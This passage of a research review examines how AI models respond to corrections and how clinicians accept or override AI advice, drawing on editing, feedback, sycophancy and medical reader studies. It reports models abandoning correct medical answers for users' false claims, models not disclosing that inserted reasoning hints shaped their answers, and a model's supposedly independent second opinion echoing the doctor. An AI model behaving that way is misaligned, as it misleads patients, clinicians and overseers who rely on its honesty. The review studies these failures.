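The same overlap affects steering, which resembles moving a concept slider more than weight editing does. A developer finds a direction d in the model's internal numbers for a named feature, such as "drug interaction", and adds α × d while the model is running. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when α returns to zero. But the value of any other feature the model reads along a direction w shifts by α(w · d), so steering one feature also changes others whose directions overlap with it. Suppressing a misleading concept's direction in an image classifier can cause harm in the same way.

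### Corrections that don't fit a single fact

Experts often disagree with a model about something larger than one fact. If a medical body redefines a disease, the criteria, the patients who meet them and the recommended treatment may all change. He and colleagues tested similar changes using news-like events, each involving several people, places or attributes. For the weight-editing methods, they used a language model to split each event into separate facts and then edited these in one at a time, whereas SCR stored the original text.

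Before any edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 7.1% of questions about the events correctly. After all the edits, it answered 14.2% correctly with AlphaEdit and 53.0% with SCR. Breaking each event into separate facts may have lost some of the connections between them, so the comparison may reflect the form of the correction as well as where the system stored it.

Editing methods, like concepts that accept only 0 or 1, also give an expert no way to express doubt about a correction. ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer as probable as possible. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points above the old one's after editing, so the model assigned almost all the probability to the new answers, which were all false. QAEdit and MedEditBench would not detect this overconfidence because they score only whether an answer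 is right.

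## Telling a language model that its reasoning is wrong

Most experts who use a language model can't edit its weights, but they can point to a step in its reasoning and explain in their own words what they think is wrong with it. The model can then fail by keeping a wrong answer despite a valid correction, or by abandoning a right answer because of a mistaken one.

| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
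|---|---|---|
| Correction is right | Error fixed | Error remains |
| Correction is wrong | Right answer lost (sycophancy) | Right answer kept |

A test needs wrong corrections to detect a model that accepts every correction, and right ones to detect a model that never changes its answer.

Suppose that in every disagreement either the expert or the model is right. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the expert is right, u the rate at which the model accepts right corrections, and w the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of disputed answers that end up right is

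p·u + (1 − p)·(1 − w).

If p is 0.7, u is 0.9 and w is 0.6, the result is 75%, barely better than the 70% from a model that always gives way. If w is 0.1 instead, the result is 90%. A study that measured only u would not distinguish these two models.

Few studies cover both rows of the table. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) came close by giving five OpenAI models 14,042 exam questions along with a student's guess. When the student named the right answer, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, rose from 68% by up to 14.7 points. When the student named a wrong one, it fell by up to 15 points. A student's guesses therefore had to be right about half the time to do more good than harm. The model did distinguish somewhat between right and wrong guesses, since right guesses fixed a net 46% of its wrong answers and wrong guesses spoiled a net 22% of its right ones. But the guesses came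 before the model had answered, so they were hints rather than corrections.

### Right corrections that don't work

The experiments in *Feedback Friction* used corrections that were nearly always right. One model, the solver, attempted a problem. If it failed, GPT-4.1 mini used the right answer, and sometimes a full worked solution, to explain what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The solvers were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7, all now well over a year old.

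Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models finished below the target, which was the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. They fell short by 15–25% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 3–8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

More detailed feedback helped. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. AIME has just 30 problems a year, though, so the gain was eight problems.

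Another language model classified why the Claude models failed on the problems they never solved. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the task and model, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver did not properly apply clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback, which accounted for about 30% of the failures on one task.

"Resistance" may be a misleading name, because a model that fails to apply a correction may simply be unable to do the step. For example, no model exceeded 20% on a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules. But inability can't explain why models often returned to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions after learning that those options were wrong, since avoiding a rejected option requires no special skill.

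The researchers ruled out several other explanations, but the cause is still unknown. The model's confidence in its first answer, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words, did not predict how well it did after feedback. The popularity of the people and things in a question, measured by Wikipedia page views, and the number of reasoning steps a problem required did not predict this either. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the problem wasn't just a few peculiar questions.

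Real users' corrections seem to work better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend took 1,000 examples of critical feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers, once with the user's comment and once without it. The revision without the comment matters because a model may fix a mistake just by trying again. They also ran the test on answers into which they had inserted an error.

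| Model | Answers revised | Issue resolved without feedback | Issue resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | From real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small (Qwen3-8B) | From real conversations | 26% | 53% |
| Large | With inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small | With inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The small model gained more in percentage points, but it had more left to fix. On the real conversations, feedback resolved a net 63% of the issues that the large model would otherwise have missed, compared with 36% for the small one. More detailed feedback again helped more. In a smaller test on inserted errors, telling the small model that there was a problem added 10.3 points, while explaining how to fix it added 31.6.

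These results are compatible with the plateau in *Feedback Friction*, because competition problems are probably harder than most of what users complain about, and a user can state the right answer outright.

For real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted an issue as resolved if the revision addressed the user's comment. They had no independent record of whether the user was right, so these figures don't measure accuracy. If a user was mistaken, a sycophantic revision would have counted as a success. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with human annotators was weak on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much better on inserted errors (0.81).

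They also had a language model compare pairs of revisions from the real conversations, one made with feedback and one without. In each pair, only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. The judging model chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on such comparisons might wrongly conclude that users' corrections are useless.

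### Editing the written reasoning

Models sometimes admit a mistake and then repeat it in the same step. To avoid this, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, let users edit the model's written reasoning directly, as they would revise a document. The program then prepares a new prompt:

1. It compares the original and edited text to find what the user changed.
2. It trims the reasoning before the edit, highlights the edit, and removes most of what came after it.
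3. It hides the old numbers in the unedited text so that the model is less likely to copy them.
4. A second language model condenses the result, and the first model answers the question again with this text as guidance.

On science and mathematics questions, editing the model's reasoning reportedly succeeded over 25% more often than objecting in conversation, and required processing about 40% less text. A correction counted as a success if the model followed it and got the targeted step right. Such editing is the closest a language model comes to a concept intervention, but the test did not measure what happens after a bad edit.

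In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open models had all solved, cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, and inserted new text, such as a faulty step or a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued from the altered reasoning eight times. In most settings, a majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

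The models often recovered by writing "Wait" and checking the inserted text. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. The most harmful edit overall was a paraphrase that kept the content but removed the hesitant phrases. After it, the models continued in the same assured style, checked themselves less and made more mistakes. An expert who tidies up a model's reasoning while correcting it might therefore do some harm without introducing any error.

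Models' resistance to bad edits is useful, but it's unclear whether they also undo good ones. Von Recum and colleagues started only from reasoning that had led to the right answer, so they did not test whether an expert could repair a faulty argument. In one of their examples, a model wrote "Wait" even after a correct inserted step, but then checked the step and accepted it.

An edit can also fail because the answer doesn't depend on the edited step. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test that replaces a step with one that contradicts it, regenerates everything after it and checks whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on a single step and leaving the others unchanged rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps. *Superficial Reflection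 or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also found that many steps were expendable when later reasoning could adapt to the change, though it tested only ten questions. If a mistake appears in several steps, an expert may have to correct all of them, which is a good reason to delete the text after an edit.

Edits can have more influence when a question has no single checkable answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning that led them to leave an expected item out of their answers. When asked why they had left it out, the models generally did not disclose the hint's influence. An expert therefore can't rely on a model's own account of whether an edit changed its answer.

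### Wrong corrections that the model accepts

Medical researchers have mostly studied the opposite failure, in which a model accepts a user's wrong answer. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, gave models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and added "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong option. In another version, the user first claimed to be a medical expert.

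The score measures how often a model switched to the wrong answer suggested by a hint, among questions it had answered correctly without one. It then subtracts an estimate of how many of those switches were random, based on how often the model switched to a wrong answer that the hint hadn't suggested. A score of 0.27 means the hint drew the model to the wrong answer about 27% of the time.

| Model | No claim of expertise | User claims to be an expert | System prompt describes the user as an expert |
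|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Claimed expertise made every model more sycophantic, some of them much more so. But most of the effect disappeared when the claim was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The information was the same, so the models can't have been weighing it consistently. (The paper's text puts GPT-5.2 at 0.05 or below even with claimed expertise, but its accuracy fell by 11 points, which fits the 0.17 in the detailed results.)

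A model can be right to give more weight to an expert. A physician is more likely than a layperson to be right about a diagnosis, so a model that weighed evidence well would change its answer more often for a physician. In these tests, however, the expert was always wrong, so any extra deference counted as a fault.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran each combination of 500 consumer-health questions, five open models and 48 conditions ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials with free-text answers. The conditions varied the user's claimed role, the evidence the user cited, whether the false claim came before or after the model's first answer, and whether the system prompt contained the verified answer. A physician checked that the false claims were false.

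Models accepted 2.5% of false claims that came with the original question, but 7.0% of those that challenged a correct answer they had already given. The table gives the rates for these later challenges, which most closely resemble a correction.

| Model | All users | Layperson | Medical student | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.7% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
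| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.6% | 7.4% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.5% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 14.1% | 9.8% | 12.7% | 20.8% |

After adjustment for differences between questions and models, a user who claimed to be a physician instead of a layperson multiplied the odds that a model would accept a false claim by 2.62. For medical students the multiplier was 2.19, and for nurses only 1.23. Claimed expertise therefore mattered, but not in proportion to actual expertise. Two of the models accepted false claims from medical students more often than from physicians.

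Citing invented research made models more likely to accept a false claim when the citation came with the original question, but less likely when it came in a later challenge (8.7% with no source, 6.6% with one and 5.7% with several). This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning assessing the user's claim and evidence when these came in a separate message. None of the trials included a true correction with a genuine source, so these results are not a reason for doctors to leave out real references.

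Models still abandoned the verified answer in 6.3% of the later challenges when it was in the system prompt, compared with 7.8% when it wasn't. So a model may follow the user's mistake even when a correct reference is available.

Ping and colleagues also found that, in two of the models, sycophancy was below 2% when the model used little of its reasoning to re-examine its earlier answer, and about 77% when it used more than 40%. Doubt had helped models recover from faulty steps in the reasoning experiments, but here it often accompanied giving up a correct answer. This is only a correlation, and a model may write more about its earlier answer because it is already moving towards the user's claim.

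These rates are much lower than some others, partly because the rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Models accepted 16.6% of false claims about how common diseases are and who is at risk, but only 1.8% of those about a disease in general or its outlook. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged all the answers, including its own. Its judgements agreed well with those of human raters (kappa = 0.87), but it might still have favoured its own answers.

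### Diagnoses that change without new evidence

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models give way to a patient's mistaken belief less often when it is further from the truth. Nine models each read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a different one for three turns without adding any symptoms. The patient's wrong beliefs ranged from a close alternative to a disease the researchers had invented.

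On average, models adopted the patient's belief 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when the belief was a close alternative. Newer commercial models adopted close alternatives less often, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These two models adopted invented diseases 0% and 2.8% of the time, respectively. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, adopted invented diseases half the time, and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, adopted them 26.2% of the time.

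Adoption rates alone understate the problem, because models often switched to a third diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations about a close alternative, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29.5%. A user doesn't need expertise, or even an alternative diagnosis, to make a model abandon its answer. When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time on average.

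Some of these changes may have been improvements, since many of the cases were difficult and the first diagnosis was often wrong. But on the easier set of exam cases, patients who insisted on a close alternative lowered accuracy by 11.3 to 31.9 points, depending on the model.

When the patient expressed doubt, models abandoned between 26.7% and 93.5% of the diagnoses they had given the highest confidence rating. Most models rarely changed these diagnoses if the patient only asked a follow-up question. An expert who expresses mild doubt to test how firm a diagnosis is may therefore learn little if the model changes it.

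The models and questions in *Feedback Friction* and the medical studies were too different for us to take u from the former and w from the latter. We also can't conclude that models in general reject too many valid corrections and accept too many mistaken ones. The same model could do either, depending on whether it can check the correction and how the user words it.

### A second opinion that has seen the first

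An expert can also influence a model without trying to correct it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomized trial in which 70 US doctors worked on cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group consulted the model from the start. The other group wrote down their own diagnoses first, then pasted them into the model along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's views.

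The conversations suggested that the model's supposedly independent list of diagnoses was not independent. To check, the researchers compared the model's list with the doctor's initial one in 58 cases. The model had seen the doctor's diagnoses in half of these cases and had answered first in the other half. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, but in only 3% where it had answered first. Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and the sample is small, but the gap for diagnoses is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

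This weakens a second opinion because agreement is informative only if the second adviser could have disagreed. Suppose a doctor's leading diagnosis is right 70% of the time. An independent model names the same disease 80% of the time when the doctor is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong. If the two agree, the probability that she is right rises to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 95%.

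If the model repeats her diagnosis in half of all cases and is independent in the rest, it will agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 55% of the time when she is wrong, so agreement raises the probability that she is right to only 79%. If she treats the model's answer as independent, she will be 95% confident instead of 79%. The model is also less likely to suggest a disease she has overlooked, and such suggestions are the main reason for asking it.

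The model was still useful in the trial. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% after the model's second opinion and 85% when they used it from the start. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but doctors who used the model from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The second opinion raised scores on those decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The overlap may still have reduced what the model added.

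Almost all the doctors said seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses (96% of those who used it from the start and 97% of those who asked for a second opinion). Some of that confidence was justified, because their scores had improved. But the survey asked about the experience as a whole, not about each case, so it can't show whether doctors became more confident when the model had merely repeated their mistakes. A doctor can get an independent view by giving the model the case in a new conversation without her own diagnosis, though she then has to decide how much to trust its answer.

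## Experiments on clinicians who accept or reject AI advice

Reader studies measure how often clinicians are right when they disagree with an AI. The clinicians, called "readers", diagnose a set of cases on their own, then diagnose the same cases with the AI's answers. The researchers compare both sets of diagnoses with a reference, such as a tissue sample or the agreed view of specialists. Because the readers can't change the AI or its concepts, these studies can't show how a model would respond to a correction, but they do indicate the most that clinicians' corrections could add.

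*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared cardiologists with an AI that looks for coronary artery disease in ultrasound scans of the heart. The cardiologists and the AI disagreed about 113 of the 625 patients for whom both gave a clear answer. The researchers had no independent diagnosis for these patients, so nobody can tell how often the cardiologists were right.

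### Thirteen clinicians and 100 ears

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that sorts photographs of eardrums by whether they show a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind it, or neither. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 photographs. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, this time with the AI's answers but without reasons or confidence scores. They typically spent three seconds on each photograph.

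The AI was right about 95 of the photographs, and with its advice the clinicians' accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of their final diagnoses were right. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 31.7% of those diagnoses were right. Across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 wrong answers and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

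| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's answer after first differing | 50 of 76 | 157 of 187 | 188 of 236 |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 155 | 181 |
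| Right answers lost | 15 | 11 | 20 |

Yi and colleagues don't report how often the AI was right when clinicians rejected its answer, but their counts imply that it was right in 64 to 69 of the 104 rejections, or about 62–66%. It was right in about half of the professors' rejections and at least 35 of the junior residents' 48.

More than a third of the AI answers that clinicians rejected were wrong, compared with 4% of those they accepted. But by the same counts, when clinicians' first answers differed from the AI's, the clinicians were right only 8–9% of the time. Correcting the AI with those first answers would have made about ten right answers wrong for every wrong answer it fixed. Using only the disagreements that remained after clinicians saw the AI's answer would have reduced that to about two.

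The AI's advice can't explain most of the 46 cases in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 33 of them, the AI was displaying the same correct diagnosis that the clinician abandoned. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation from one reading to the next. They also suggest that the AI led some professors to see disease where there was none, but by their counts, wrong advice could account for at most two of the professors' 15 changes from correct to wrong.

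Nobody read the photographs twice without the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Two otologists labelled every photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. The AI had learned from photographs labelled in the same way, so the reference labels also favoured it. A professor who drew the line between "fluid" and "neither" differently from the otologists would count as wrong.

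### Why the result depends on the AI's accuracy

The calculation for the sparrow task showed that people's disagreements with a model are right less often when the model is more accurate. The same effect can explain the low figure in the ear study. When the ear clinicians were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer about 85% of the time. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the right answer about 30% of the time. Suppose another group changes its answers at these rates when choosing between two diagnoses, is right 64% of the time alone, and makes mistakes independently of the AI.

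With an AI that is right 95% of the time, these clinicians would reject its answer in about 74 of every 1,000 cases and be right in 22 of those, or 30%, close to the actual figure of 31.7%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, they would reject about 153 answers and be right in 112, or 73%. A low success rate for rejections therefore doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians have poor judgement.

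The AI's accuracy also determines how sure a clinician should be before overruling it. Let p be her confidence in her own diagnosis and a the AI's accuracy. If there are two possible diagnoses, her confidence is well calibrated and the AI's mistakes are independent of hers, the probability that she is right when they disagree is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a],

which is above one half only if p is greater than a. The 61 cardiologists whom Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed wanted 65–69% confidence in their own diagnosis before disregarding an AI. That threshold suits an AI that is right about two thirds of the time. Someone who was 67% sure and overruled an AI with 95% accuracy would be right about 10% of the time. The survey asked about AI tools in general, however, and the cardiologists might demand more of themselves if they knew that a particular tool was very accurate.

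### Good advice that endoscopists disregarded

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and its precursors in 96 videos of the condition. The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay, and tissue samples were the reference standard. The endoscopists watched half the videos first without the AI and then with it, and the other half in the opposite order.

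In 165 of 1,034 decisions (15.95%), the endoscopist gave a wrong answer although the AI was right. In 154 of these they had been wrong from the start and didn't change their minds. In the other 11 they abandoned a right answer that the AI supported. (The paper's abstract describes these 11 as 9% of initially correct diagnoses, but they are 9% of the decisions that changed, and under 2% of the initially correct ones.)

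The counts in the two papers allow a direct comparison:

| | Ear disease | Barrett's oesophagus |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone was right | 95% | 85% |
| Clinicians were right without the AI | 64% | 69% |
| Clinicians were right with the AI | 90% | 74% |
| Switched to the right answer when only the AI had been right | about 85% | 36% |
| Kept the right answer when only the clinician had been right | about 70% | 71% |

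Both groups resisted bad advice about equally well, but the endoscopists were much more reluctant to take good advice, possibly because they had just given their first answer. The ear clinicians had given theirs three months earlier and were starting afresh. The form of the advice may also have mattered, because the ear AI named a diagnosis and the endoscopy AI displayed a marking that sometimes flickered. Of the changes that fixed an error, 82.2% followed a marking that stayed on screen for more than three seconds, compared with 37.5% of the changes that introduced an error. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, only that it "did not feel right".

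Following the AI every time would have produced a net gain of 110 correct answers, or about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have made about 16% more of the assessments correct, but they don't subtract the 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI was wrong. The net gain is still large, and it means that the endoscopists' judgement, on balance, made the AI's answers worse.

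### Seniority can help or hurt

The professors in the ear study knew the most, but with the AI they were less accurate than the senior residents. They accepted its answers less often, but this explains little of the gap, because accepting every answer they rejected would have raised their accuracy from 89.7% to about 91% at most. They also abandoned right answers more often than the senior residents (in 5.0% of assessments versus 2.2%), and the AI had agreed with most of the answers they abandoned. In the Barrett's study, accuracy rose from 71% to 74% among the four experts and from 68% to 75% among the 18 non-experts. When only the AI had been right, the experts switched to the right answer 28% of the time and the non-experts 38%. Both studies included few senior clinicians, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

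Reluctance to accept AI advice is more useful when the advice is bad. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A senior doctor's scepticism can therefore protect patients from a poor model's mistakes, but it can also reduce how much they benefit when the model is good.

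### Do clinical reasons help doctors spot bad advice?

Clinicians who can see why a model reached its answer might be better at deciding when to reject it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an AI that looks for features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate it. The 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and the features it was based on, which the AI named and outlined on the image.

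The AI's diagnosis raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the features raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Heatmaps gave a similarly small benefit to 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not significant.

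A later experiment by the same group, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw the features it had identified (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest that it helped to use a more accurate model, show only the feature it was most confident about, and not ask for confidence and trust ratings after every image.

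The dermatologists always received the features second, on images they had already seen, so repetition may have contributed to the gain. Agreement with the AI also rose from 85.5% to 87.4% in the cases with eye-tracking data, so some of the gain may have come from following a good model more often rather than judging its answers better.

In the 2024 experiment, clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong answers 63% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% of the time when they also saw the features. The increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the features helped clinicians catch mistakes.

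Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians cases of respiratory failure, some with advice from deliberately biased models. One model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for that model highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Biased advice lowered accuracy from a baseline of 73%, by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

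A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction but doesn't name what the model detected there. A clinician might more easily reject a diagnosis of pneumonia if the stated reason were "low bone density", but the trial did not test named concepts. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations did make clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing views of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

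Clinical features may be a weak guide to a model's mistakes because clinicians disagree about them too. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, Chanda and colleagues scored how much two lists of features overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap averaged 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. An unexpected feature on the AI's list is therefore poor evidence that the AI is wrong, and a dermatologist who corrected the list would often be replacing one debatable judgement with another.

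A doctor, like a model, may recognise a feature correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which residents assigned breast images to standard risk categories and chose what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had named the right category still changed their plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

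### Trust and confidence

Clinicians' trust in the melanoma AI's decisions rose by 17.52% in the 2024 experiment when they could see its features. But trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. The level of certainty the AI displayed made no difference to their trust (6.95 when it was high and 6.96 when it was low).

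The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.25% when the features appeared, although their accuracy hardly changed. They may have been too cautious before, so the increase doesn't prove that they became overconfident. They had also already seen the images, and familiarity alone can raise confidence. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) also raises the possibility of a familiarity effect, in a study of clinicians who estimated the age of a pregnancy in three stages. Adding explanations in the last stage did not significantly change how much they relied on the AI or said they trusted it, but their confidence increased. Those who found the explanations helpful gave more high and more low confidence ratings, which suggests that they used the explanations to decide when to be confident.

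In the Barrett's study, endoscopists' confidence rose when they gained the AI overlay and fell when they lost it, but losing the overlay did not lower their accuracy. Those who lost it had just watched the same videos with the AI's markings, so they may have remembered what the AI had marked.

Endoscopists' confidence also rose when they changed their minds, whether or not the change was right. On a scale from 0 to 9, it went from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected an error and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they introduced one. The second increase was at least as large as the first, but it was based on only 31 decisions and was not statistically significant. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

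In the 2025 experiment, Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists who saw only the AI's diagnosis paused their gaze on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed with it and 14.2 when they agreed. When they also saw the features, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Disagreement seems to prompt a closer look, so clinicians may pay the least attention to mistakes they share with the AI.

### When the AI offers information instead of an answer

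An AI can also give clinicians partial information to consider, rather than a diagnosis to accept or reject. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system used the 100 most similar past patients to provide information such as unusual features of the case, the risk of death, or what other doctors had done. Some versions also recommended a treatment. The study had no record of the best treatment for each patient, so it can show how the information changed physicians' thinking but not whether their decisions improved.

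Merely mentioning a treatment could lead physicians to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) on the screen considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. Some physicians also dropped a plan after learning that very few colleagues had chosen it for similar patients, although an uncommon treatment may still be the right one.

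Physicians rarely adopted a plan that conflicted with their first assessment. They did so when something surprising in the AI's output led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition. More often, the AI's information matched what they already thought and made them more confident. Disagreeing with the AI could also improve their reasoning. One physician rejected the advice to withhold drugs that raise blood pressure, looked for a reason the patient needed them, and arrived at a possible kidney complication of liver disease.

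The cue most like a concept in a CBM was a list of the patient's unusual features. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues note that the AI would have suggested the opposite. The flag was useful because it named something the physicians could check.

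## Hospital records of overridden alerts

Hospitals have recorded millions of cases in which clinicians overrode software, far more than any controlled reader study could collect. Most involve medication alerts, which warn a doctor that a prescription may be unsafe. The records come from routine care, but they seldom include an independent judgement of whether the clinician was right. The software also usually follows rules written by people, not a model that learned from data.

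### What happens when an alert appears

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical system in two Saudi hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order and the patient's records against a set of rules and shows an alert if a rule applies. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by going ahead unchanged and choosing a reason from a menu. An alert that can be overridden is called a "soft stop", whereas a "hard stop" would block the order.

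Some rules involve a calculation. In the Boston clinics studied in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), the software used a patient's age, weight and a blood test to estimate how well the kidneys were clearing waste. If the estimate was below 50 millilitres a minute, the software changed the suggested dose or frequency of certain drugs and linked to alternatives.

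A rule like this applies the same threshold to everyone, including a patient who has taken the drug safely for years. But its developers can read it and change the faulty line, which they can't do with a trained network. A learned system can grade its alerts by strength. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) tested one on past records and found that 25% of the weakest alerts and 66% of the strongest were true. The error rates of rule-based alerts therefore don't carry over to learned models, but with both it is hard to tell whether the alert or the clinician was right.

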